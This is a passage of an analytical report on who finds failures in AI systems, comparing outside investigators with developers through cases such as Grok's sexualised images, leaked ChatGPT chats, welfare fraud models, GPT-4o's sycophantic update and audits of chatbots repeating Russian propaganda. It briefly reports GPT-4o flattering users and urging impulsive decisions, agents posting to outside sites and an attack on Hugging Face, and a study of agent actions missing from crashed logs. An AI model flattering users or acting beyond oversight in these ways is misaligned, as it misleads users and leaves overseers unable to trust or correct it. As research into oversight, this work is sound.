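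xAI did not fail to detect the problem. On 28 December, by AI Forensics' timeline, Grok's account acknowledged having made sexualised images of two young girls, and the largest wave came after that. The failure fits best among those that a developer detected but did not recognise as serious. X's own paperwork points the same way. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Oregon and Virginia allege that the company chose weak safeguards to attract users. If they can prove it, xAI did not miss the failure at all.

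Oh worked alone, and Bloomberg published her result the day after she finished counting. Bouchaud is the only researcher credited on AI Forensics' report, which appeared on 5 January, three days after the data collection. Both results were published before xAI restricted anything. CCDH and the New York Times, whose article had three authors and a contributor, published their totals on 22 January, after both restrictions. Those totals gave regulators and courts a better idea of the scale, but they cannot have prompted xAI's changes that month.

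### Tracing shared ChatGPT conversations

The counts covered only the images Grok posted on X. What people made on Grok's website was supposed to be private, but heise explains that Google could index it once a user pressed the "share" button. Investigators found videos there that were more extreme than anything on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported suspected images of minors to French authorities. These conversations cannot show how often people use Grok this way, since the ones outsiders can find are unlikely to be typical.

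ChatGPT users had run into a similar problem in the summer of 2025. When someone shared a conversation, OpenAI put a copy on a public web page whose address always began with the same few words. The rest of the address was long and random, so in practice only people who had the link could open the page. But the sharing window also had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". If users ticked it, search engines could list the page, as smaller text under the box explained.

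The pages were easy to find because their addresses all began the same way. Google lets anyone restrict a search to one part of a website, so an investigator could search only ChatGPT's shared pages and add a word such as "therapist" or "salary". On 30 July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that such a search brought up nearly 4,500 conversations. The pages did not show the account holder's name, but people had typed names, workplaces and medical details into the conversations.

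OpenAI removed the option the next day. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and said it had given people too many chances to share things by accident. He also said users had to opt in twice, by sharing the chat and then ticking the box, and that OpenAI was working with search engines to remove the pages. Both points are fair, but someone sending a recipe to a friend may well tick the box without considering that the chat could appear in Google results.

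Copies of shared ChatGPT conversations remained online after the pages were removed from Google. Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research who writes the newsletter Digital Digging, found more than 110,000 of them in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves old versions of web pages. The news site 404 Media reported separately that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations that Google had indexed.

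Adding these numbers could count some conversations twice, because the same conversation can be in both collections. The first figure was much lower, probably because Google shows only some of the pages it knows about. The archive may also have saved pages whose owners never ticked the box, since it can copy any public page whose address it finds. So none of the three figures is a count of people who misunderstood the option.

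OpenAI had designed the feature and knew it would make chats searchable, but misjudged how many people would expose something private. This too was a failure that the developer knew about but did not recognise as serious. Fast Company's article had one author, and van Ess did his archive search within days. Both investigators used the same skills as the volunteers who later looked for traces of OpenAI's agents, and needed no access beyond a browser.

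### Obtaining the welfare models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A welfare office's fraud model usually leaves no public evidence to count or trace. People who receive benefits may learn that an investigator is coming but not that a computer chose them. To find out how such a system treats different groups, an outsider needs the model or help from someone who has it.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, sent freedom of information requests to authorities across Europe. Most refused to release anything that would allow a proper test. Rotterdam was the exception, and reporters obtained its model and training data. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published the results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

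Rotterdam had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their supposed risk of fraud or error, and had investigated people with the highest scores. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. It consisted of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorted people by a series of yes-or-no questions and raised or lowered their scores. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones.

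Since the reporters had the model, they could run it as often as they liked. They scored the people in the training data and compared groups. They also built fictional profiles and changed one characteristic at a time, such as sex or knowledge of Dutch, and kept the rest the same. The second test matters because groups' average scores could differ for innocent reasons. Parents, for example, might make more mistakes on their forms because their rules are more complicated. If the score changes when only one answer changes, that answer itself makes a person look more or less suspicious to the model.

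Women, parents and people with poor Dutch received higher scores, other things being equal. A combination of these characteristics could move someone who had done nothing wrong into the group that the city investigated. The test does not show how many people the city wrongly investigated, because that also depends on who was on welfare in a given year and what city staff did with the list. The training data were also a weakness, because if investigators had looked harder at some groups in the past, they would have found more errors there, and the model would have learned to give those groups higher scores.

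The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after Rotterdam's Court of Audit, an official watchdog, warned that it could produce biased results. The reporters later showed how the bias worked, and the city acknowledged the risk when they presented their findings. The developer appears not to have detected the failure during the four years the model was in use, although the city could have run the same tests on its own computers at any time. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* had five authors, and the wider investigation took about two years, much of it spent on requests and refusals.

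Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, and let outsiders examine the attempt. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their joint investigation in June 2025. Smart Check scored welfare applicants on 15 characteristics and left out sex and nationality. It was also a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score, so people can inspect how it reached a result.

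Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters the applicants' records. Instead, the reporters wrote the code for their tests, and the city ran it on the real data and returned the totals. This let the reporters compare how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust that the city ran the code as written.

The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants, even though it had no direct information about nationality or sex. Other characteristics can stand in for those that a developer leaves out. The city's developers corrected for the bias by giving some past cases more weight in training, which reduced the differences on the historical data. When Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often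 instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

Amsterdam ended the pilot that November and did not put Smart Check into regular use. The city had found the bias through its own testing, had taken it seriously and was open with the reporters, so it did not miss this failure in any of the three ways. The outsiders' work was still useful because it let people who distrusted the city check its account. Three reporters wrote the main English-language article, which appeared about a year and a half after the pilot ended.

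## Why do well-funded developers miss what small groups find?

A developer with money and access can still miss a failure, as Rotterdam's fraud model shows. It may look in the wrong places, its testers may all search in the same way, or it may have reasons not to act on what they find.

### More testers or better-placed ones

Suppose *n* people look for a flaw, and each independently has the same chance *p* of finding it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Money mostly increases *n*, while knowing where to look, or being able to understand what is there, raises *p*.

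If a flaw appears only in one language, testers who cannot read that language have no chance of finding it (*p* = 0), whether a developer hires one thousand of them or two thousand. Three testers who can read the language, each with *p* = 0.3, have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent chance of finding the flaw between them.

The example depends heavily on the thousand testers having zero chance of finding the flaw. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, perhaps because a few of them paste the text into a translation program, together they would find it 63 per cent of the time, almost as often as the three speakers. At one in ten thousand, they would find it about 10 per cent of the time, and the developer would need some 10,700 testers to match the speakers. Machine translation has probably made it possible for people who don't speak a language to find many flaws they would otherwise miss. But it doesn't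 always help, as when Facebook's software translated a call to kill Muslims as a remark about a rainbow.

The formula also assumes that the searches are independent. A thousand testers who work through the same list of prompts are closer to one tester than to a thousand. The same goes for a million automated prompts that all test for the same thing.

Poor coverage only partly explains why developers miss these failures, since a rich developer could hire the three speakers. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics needed only thirteen people to code the answers of Microsoft's chatbot, and Microsoft could easily have paid for that. Somebody at the company also has to notice the gap and think it worth closing.

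### Do outsiders find different flaws?

Outsiders help a developer most when they find flaws that others miss. The best data on this come from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

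Individual researchers soon ran out of bugs they could find. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's *k*th bug fell as *k*^−1.85, which makes a tenth bug about 70 times rarer than a first. Across all the programmes together, a tenth bug was only about 11 times rarer. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers are "complements" rather than substitutes. Each has different skills, exhausts what those skills can find in one product, and does better by moving to another. They advise companies to recruit newcomers instead of trying to keep their best performers.

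The growth figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from records of rewards, which apparently leave out researchers who searched and found nothing. Everyone counted has therefore found at least one bug, and that alone would make the number of finds rise roughly in step with the number of researchers. Well-known companies may also attract more researchers and have more bugs. And since programmes typically don't pay for duplicates, reward records can't show how often two people found the same bug.

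*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 31,000 security reports on the web browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). The data covered duplicates and insiders.

| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from insiders | 13,137 (52%) | 4,229 (70%) |
| Reports from outsiders | 12,221 (48%) | 1,837 (30%) |
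| Flaws in public versions that someone else also found | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development versions that someone else also found | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Insiders filed more reports on both browsers, but the two groups tended to find different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after releasing it. The groups also differed, by more than chance would explain, in the severity of the flaws they found and the parts of the browser where they found them.

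Part of the difference comes from timing. About 79 per cent of the outsiders' Chromium reports concerned versions already in public use, compared with 50 per cent of the insiders'. Staff see the code first and fix much of what they find, so outsiders search for the flaws that staff missed. Outsiders can therefore be useful without being better searchers. The low rates of rediscovery should also be interpreted cautiously, because nobody can rediscover a flaw after the developer has repaired it, and Chromium's developers repaired flaws in development versions within 12 days on average.

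Outsiders can read the source code of both browsers. Independent investigators of a commercial chatbot can usually see only its answers, so they would probably find a smaller share of its flaws than browser researchers find in a browser.

AI models that search for flaws also differ in what they find. Echo, a security company, gave the same code from three open-source projects to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. Echo's announcement, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports that the models produced 446 potential findings, which filtering cut to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 (83 per cent) were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. The cheapest model, which cost about $22 to run, found valid issues that the most expensive, at $303, missed.

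This is at best an analogy for human investigators, and Echo sells a product that runs several models together. The announcement also doesn't say how much two runs of the *same* model overlap. Models vary from one run to the next, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Some of the issues were also less serious than the models rated them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 55 issues rated high or critical went to further testing, which confirmed 31 as high severity. Any false findings among the 121 would inflate the disagreement, because two models are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw.

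### Estimating what both groups missed

The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists count fish this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many that nobody has caught. Software engineers have long applied the method to the defects that inspectors find, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

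If one group finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For example, if insiders find 80 flaws and outsiders find 30, with 6 on both lists, the insiders found a fifth of the outsiders' flaws. If they also found a fifth of all flaws, the total is 400. The two groups have found 80 + 30 − 6 = 104 different flaws, so about 296 remain.

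This estimate is very rough because there are so few shared flaws. One fewer shared flaw would raise the total to 480, and one more would lower it to 343. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 358, with a 95 per cent range from about 150 to 570.

The method also makes assumptions that AI flaws seldom meet. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four: being on one list must not affect an item's chance of being on the other, analysts must be able to match entries correctly, every item must be equally easy to find, and the population must not change.

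The most important assumption is that the two lists are independent. If a flaw that one group finds is more likely to be found by the other, the estimate is too low, and if it is less likely, the estimate is too high, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains. A large overlap can therefore mean that the two groups have found nearly everything or that they have looked in the same place. Suppose there are 400 flaws, but both groups test only in English, where 100 of them are. Insiders again find 80 and outsiders 30, but now about 24 would be on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 30 / 24 = 100, so the estimate misses the 300 flaws in other languages.

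For AI products, the estimate could be too low because both groups probably concentrate on popular products and obvious faults. It could also be too high because staff test unreleased models and fix flaws before an outsider could find them, which reduces the overlap. False reports also raise the estimate. If 10 of the 30 flaws outsiders reported were not real flaws, the estimate should have been 267 instead of 400.

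According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking whether two lists are independent takes at least one more source. Even a third source may not be enough. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count actions missing from an AI agent's logs, in tests where the true number was known. On a system whose logging programs were deliberately crashed, the 95 per cent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, though another 23 runs had to be discarded. Without a record of what the agent had changed by the end, the two remaining logs gave a correct range in only 10 of the 277.

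In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in that final record. The range then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent. It was barely any wider, so an analyst looking at the result would have had no hint that it was wrong.

To apply the formula to insiders and outsiders, a researcher would need a list of every flaw the developer's staff had found, including those they fixed before release. Developers don't generally publish such lists, so any figure for the number of undiscovered flaws in a commercial AI system is guesswork.

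### When testers notice and the company releases anyway

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had realised something was wrong, and it began restoring the older version the next day. OpenAI described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

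OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had specifically flagged it in this version, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

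A trial with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the trial had much the same blind spot as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes that this weakened a signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial then measured, among other things, whether users approved of the result, and people often like being flattered.

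OpenAI partly failed to detect the problem and partly failed to recognise it. The testers had a fair chance of finding it, but OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements, even when the metrics are good. This may be difficult, because testers probably feel uneasy about some updates that turn out fine. OpenAI did not disclose how often this happens.

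A small outside group can investigate a hunch more easily because it has no product to delay. But outsiders could not have stopped the sycophantic update, because most of them first saw it at its release.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

OpenAI blamed its tests and its judgement for the episode and did not mention commercial pressure. Incentives are hard to study in AI companies, but research on corporate fraud provides good evidence about them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it.

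The companies' own governance accounted for roughly a third of the cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 per cent, and industry regulators and the media 13 per cent each. Auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, exposed 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, exposed 7 per cent.

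Access to inside information raised by 15 percentage points the chance that a given kind of person would expose a fraud. But when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero, and the media's share rose to 24 per cent. Journalists seem willing to investigate without inside access when the story is big enough. Those who broke such stories were more likely than comparable colleagues to find a better job.

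Incentives mattered for insiders as well. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where American law often lets whistleblowers claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client.

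Auditors' share of the fraud cases detected rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a 2002 standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. They already had access to the companies' books, so the increase suggests that much of the earlier problem was motivation, though fear after the scandals may have motivated them as much as the new standard did.

These figures cover only frauds that came to light, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, in which case the media deserve less credit. Fraud resembles failures that a developer conceals more than ones it has never noticed. The German wiki fits the pattern of concealment fairly well, but Microsoft's wrong answers about Swiss and German elections do not, because nothing suggests the company knew about them beforehand.

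### What only insiders can find

Developers' own discoveries get less attention, particularly when they fix a flaw before anyone outside has seen it. A collection of famous failures will therefore make outsiders look better at finding flaws than they are. Insiders filed most of the browser reports even though outsiders could read the same code, and AI developers have much more of an advantage in access than browser developers do.

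Developers can see how people use their products, for example. OpenAI has used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to search real conversations for signs in users' replies that ChatGPT has done something wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presents this as a way to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Outsiders have only the conversations that people share, deliberately or by accident.

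Developers also use models that outsiders can't access. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that staff using an unreleased model for long-running tasks had seen new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. An employee who posts as roon, quoted on the blog thezvi, said the pause had hurt the company's internal work. If so, OpenAI put safety ahead of speed in this case, though the only accounts come from OpenAI and its staff.

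Logs and reasoning records make some searches far easier. If an engineer with the right logs has a 90 per cent chance of spotting agents that post to outside websites, and a volunteer searching the web has a 1 per cent chance, it would take about 230 volunteers to match the engineer. The engineer can also see the task the agents were given and their reasoning about it.

But the engineer has to be looking, and somebody has to act on the result. OpenAI's staff got an alert before the attack on Hugging Face but let the run continue.

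### When each side has the advantage

Small outside groups tend to do better when:

- the failure leaves traces in public, such as posts, pictures or web pages;
- recognising it takes a language or local knowledge that the developer's testers lack;
- the developer's tests share a blind spot with the way it trained the system;
- the developer knows about the failure but would rather not publicise it.

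Developers tend to do better when:

- the model is unreleased, or the failure occurs only in internal use;
- the evidence is in logs, reasoning records or private conversations;
- the failure is so rare that finding it takes an enormous number of attempts;
- staff have both a reason to report problems and the authority to delay a release.

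## How often are outsiders wrong, and what can they not see?

No study appears to have measured an overall error rate for outside audits of AI systems. Nobody has a full list of findings to check, which is also true of open-source investigations. With AI systems, often only the developer has the evidence needed to check a finding. A mistake like Bellingcat's about the MH17 satellite images could therefore go unnoticed in an obscure chatbot audit.

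The next best method is to compare audits of much the same question. Several groups have tested how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, and their results range from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, yet the network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network's intended audience was AI. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time.

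NewsGuard picked 15 false claims and wrote three prompts for each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, a third repeated the false claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent gave no real answer. In 56 cases, a chatbot linked directly to a Pravda article that spread a false claim.

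Less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published, four researchers ran a rival audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda did not endorse the claim, although ten presented it as one of several "conflicting reports".

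### Why the two figures differ

The wording of the questions probably matters most. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The rival audit's version was "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", followed by a request for a yes or no. All 13 of its questions were neutral in this way, while two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign.

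NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three styles, so outsiders cannot work out how often a neutral question produced a false answer. But four of the ten chatbots repeated an invented story in response to a neutral question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

The choice of chatbots can explain only part of the gap. NewsGuard tested the same four brands and six others but did not publish individual scores. If the four had repeated false claims in only 5 per cent of their 180 answers, the other six would have had to do so in 53 per cent of theirs to bring the total to a third. That is possible but seems unlikely.

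The way NewsGuard classified answers accounts for a little more. It counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. In a 2024 audit, it reported such answers separately. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Including the answers with disclaimers raises the rate from 27 to 32 per cent. If the proportions were similar in 2025, excluding such answers would have lowered NewsGuard's figure by about five points.

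Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of lumping together false claims that chatbots repeated and false claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That criticism is too harsh given NewsGuard's scoring guide, which counts an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is fair.

Chance also affects the results, because both audits rest on very few claims. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. Two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, so different questions or one more chatbot like it could have changed the result substantially. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 and 33 per cent, but neither figure is precise.

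NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and propagandists use them to write false stories. An audit that asked only polite questions would miss these uses. NewsGuard also argues that a later test will often find fewer errors, because by then journalists have debunked the claims and developers have updated their products. That may well have happened here, since NewsGuard's own widely cited report had drawn attention to several of the claims before the rival team tested them.

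Both arguments are reasonable, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one NewsGuard drew. A test that mixes ordinary questions with deliberate attempts to cause a failure shows that chatbots are vulnerable, but not how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. And if results legitimately change within weeks, outsiders need the original prompts and answers to check the work. NewsGuard offers prompts to researchers who ask, but it has given them newer claims for replication.

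### Data voids or deliberate manipulation?

The teams also disagreed about the cause. NewsGuard blamed "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models train on it or find it when they search. Alyukov and colleagues blamed data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot that searches for them may find only bad sources.

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming worked broadly, Pravda links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. None appeared in answers to their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five questions taken from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 Pravda citations, and five that closely followed obscure Pravda stories produced 20. This pattern is suggestive, but almost all the citations came from Copilot, so it may reflect how one product searches the web. The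 researchers also did not measure how much reliable coverage each topic had.

NewsGuard's evidence for its explanation was weaker. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published, so it almost certainly found the article by searching rather than learning it in training. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million propaganda articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but its audit found citations to 92 articles.

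The two explanations can both be true. An invented event is at first a data void, because no reliable outlet has covered it. A propagandist can therefore create a void and fill it with the same article. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could aim at voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. Testing chatbots' answers cannot settle whether the network aims at voids, because that is a question about its intentions.

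Propaganda can also influence models through training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that a 2026 paper in *Nature* found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the state's control of Chinese media. But the Chinese government has shaped most Chinese-language news for decades, so it has far more influence on training data than 150 little-read websites that have published for only a few years.

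### What the 2026 audits found

NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on another test in July 2026. They took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question for each, but this time no malign prompts. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR published its coding rules and compared the chatbots with search engines, which were more likely to leave a false story unchallenged. Without that comparison, readers might have concluded that an ordinary search was safer.

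Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. It tested five models on them in English, French and German and collected about 3,000 answers (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 per cent of the answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctioned source. Counting those answers as failures would raise the failure rate from about 17 to about 48 per cent.

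The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses websites for disinformation, looked for data voids by asking AI models about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and a model from the French company Mistral each repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. GDI defined repeating broadly, counting, for example, an answer in which Claude attributed the claim about Volnoye to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that no independent source had confirmed it. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral's model did so in about 34 per cent.

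The largest audit by far is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When a question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news.

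| Audit | Chatbots or models | Answers | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 | 450 | 15 false claims, in neutral, leading and malign prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | 13 neutral questions | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 6 | 180 | 15 false claims, in neutral and leading questions | Anything less than a full debunk | About 25% |
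| Demos | 5 | About 3,000 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 17% |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Earlier audits reported high rates of chatbots spreading propaganda mostly because auditors selected claims that were likely to fool a chatbot and, in some cases, counted cautious answers as failures. Greene and Shapiro say in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that these audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size can't be the main reason, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but as likely to be too low as too high.

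A chatbot is therefore unlikely to repeat Kremlin propaganda when someone asks an ordinary question about the war. The risk is much higher for questions about obscure events that only Russian outlets have reported. NewsGuard found a real weakness, but its claim that propaganda had "infected" Western AI worldwide went well beyond its evidence.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS risk score

Investigators can also get their figures right and still face a dispute about what the figures mean. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, did not disclose how it calculated the scores. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked court records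 to see who had been charged with a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those not charged again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those charged again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Charged again, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people. Among defendants who were not charged again, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. Among those who were charged again, white people were more likely to have a low score.

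Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that ProPublica had applied the wrong standard, and that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. About 60 per cent of defendants with a medium or high score were charged again, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could read the score the same way for both.

Both sets of figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when one group has a higher base rate, meaning here that a larger share of the group is charged again.

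An invented example shows why. Two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in group A and 250 in group B will reoffend. A score flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and two thirds of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 400 people who will reoffend and 200 (40 per cent) of the 500 who will not. In group B it flags 200 people who will reoffend and 100 (13 per cent) of the 750 who will not. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in group A. Raising the threshold for group A would reduce its false alarms, but the score would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, or the share of flagged people who reoffend would no longer match group B's.

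The general formula is *FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*). *FPR* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags, *p* is the base rate, *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different base rates, their *FPR* must differ.

The theorem does not determine which standard a court should prefer. A judge may reasonably want a score that means the same for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about false alarms, particularly if a high score can keep someone in jail before trial. ProPublica's headline finding of bias and Northpointe's defence therefore both depended on a moral judgement as well as on the error rates. The data also record charges rather than crimes, so heavier policing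 of Black neighbourhoods could have raised the base rate, and neither side's calculation corrects for this.

ProPublica published its data and code, which allowed others to find a mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that the reporters had kept some reoffenders whom the two-year rule should have excluded. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent and affected the figures for how often people with high scores reoffended. It barely changed the false alarm rates at the centre of the story.

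### What limits outside work, and what helps

Chatbots often change before anyone can repeat a test. In a small trial for *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva asked four chatbots whether investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Zelensky. Perplexity confirmed this invented story, then a week later called it an unverified rumour. Academic publishing adds a longer delay. The audits in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 and 2024, so the team later repeated some of the work on current models, according to a co-author's site, solomonmg. Investigators can at least save every answer with the date, model version and settings, and ask each question several times. GDI asked Mistral's model about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

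Developers often object that auditors' prompts are unrepresentative. Google called the questions in the NPR test "rare", and few people probably do ask about a fake petition in Taiwan. Only developers know what users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish summary data. Until they do, auditors can choose questions by a stated rule, report results separately for neutral and hostile prompts, and publish the prompts along with the answers. However, publishing the prompts lets a developer fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Auditors can guard against such narrow fixes by holding back similar questions for a later test.

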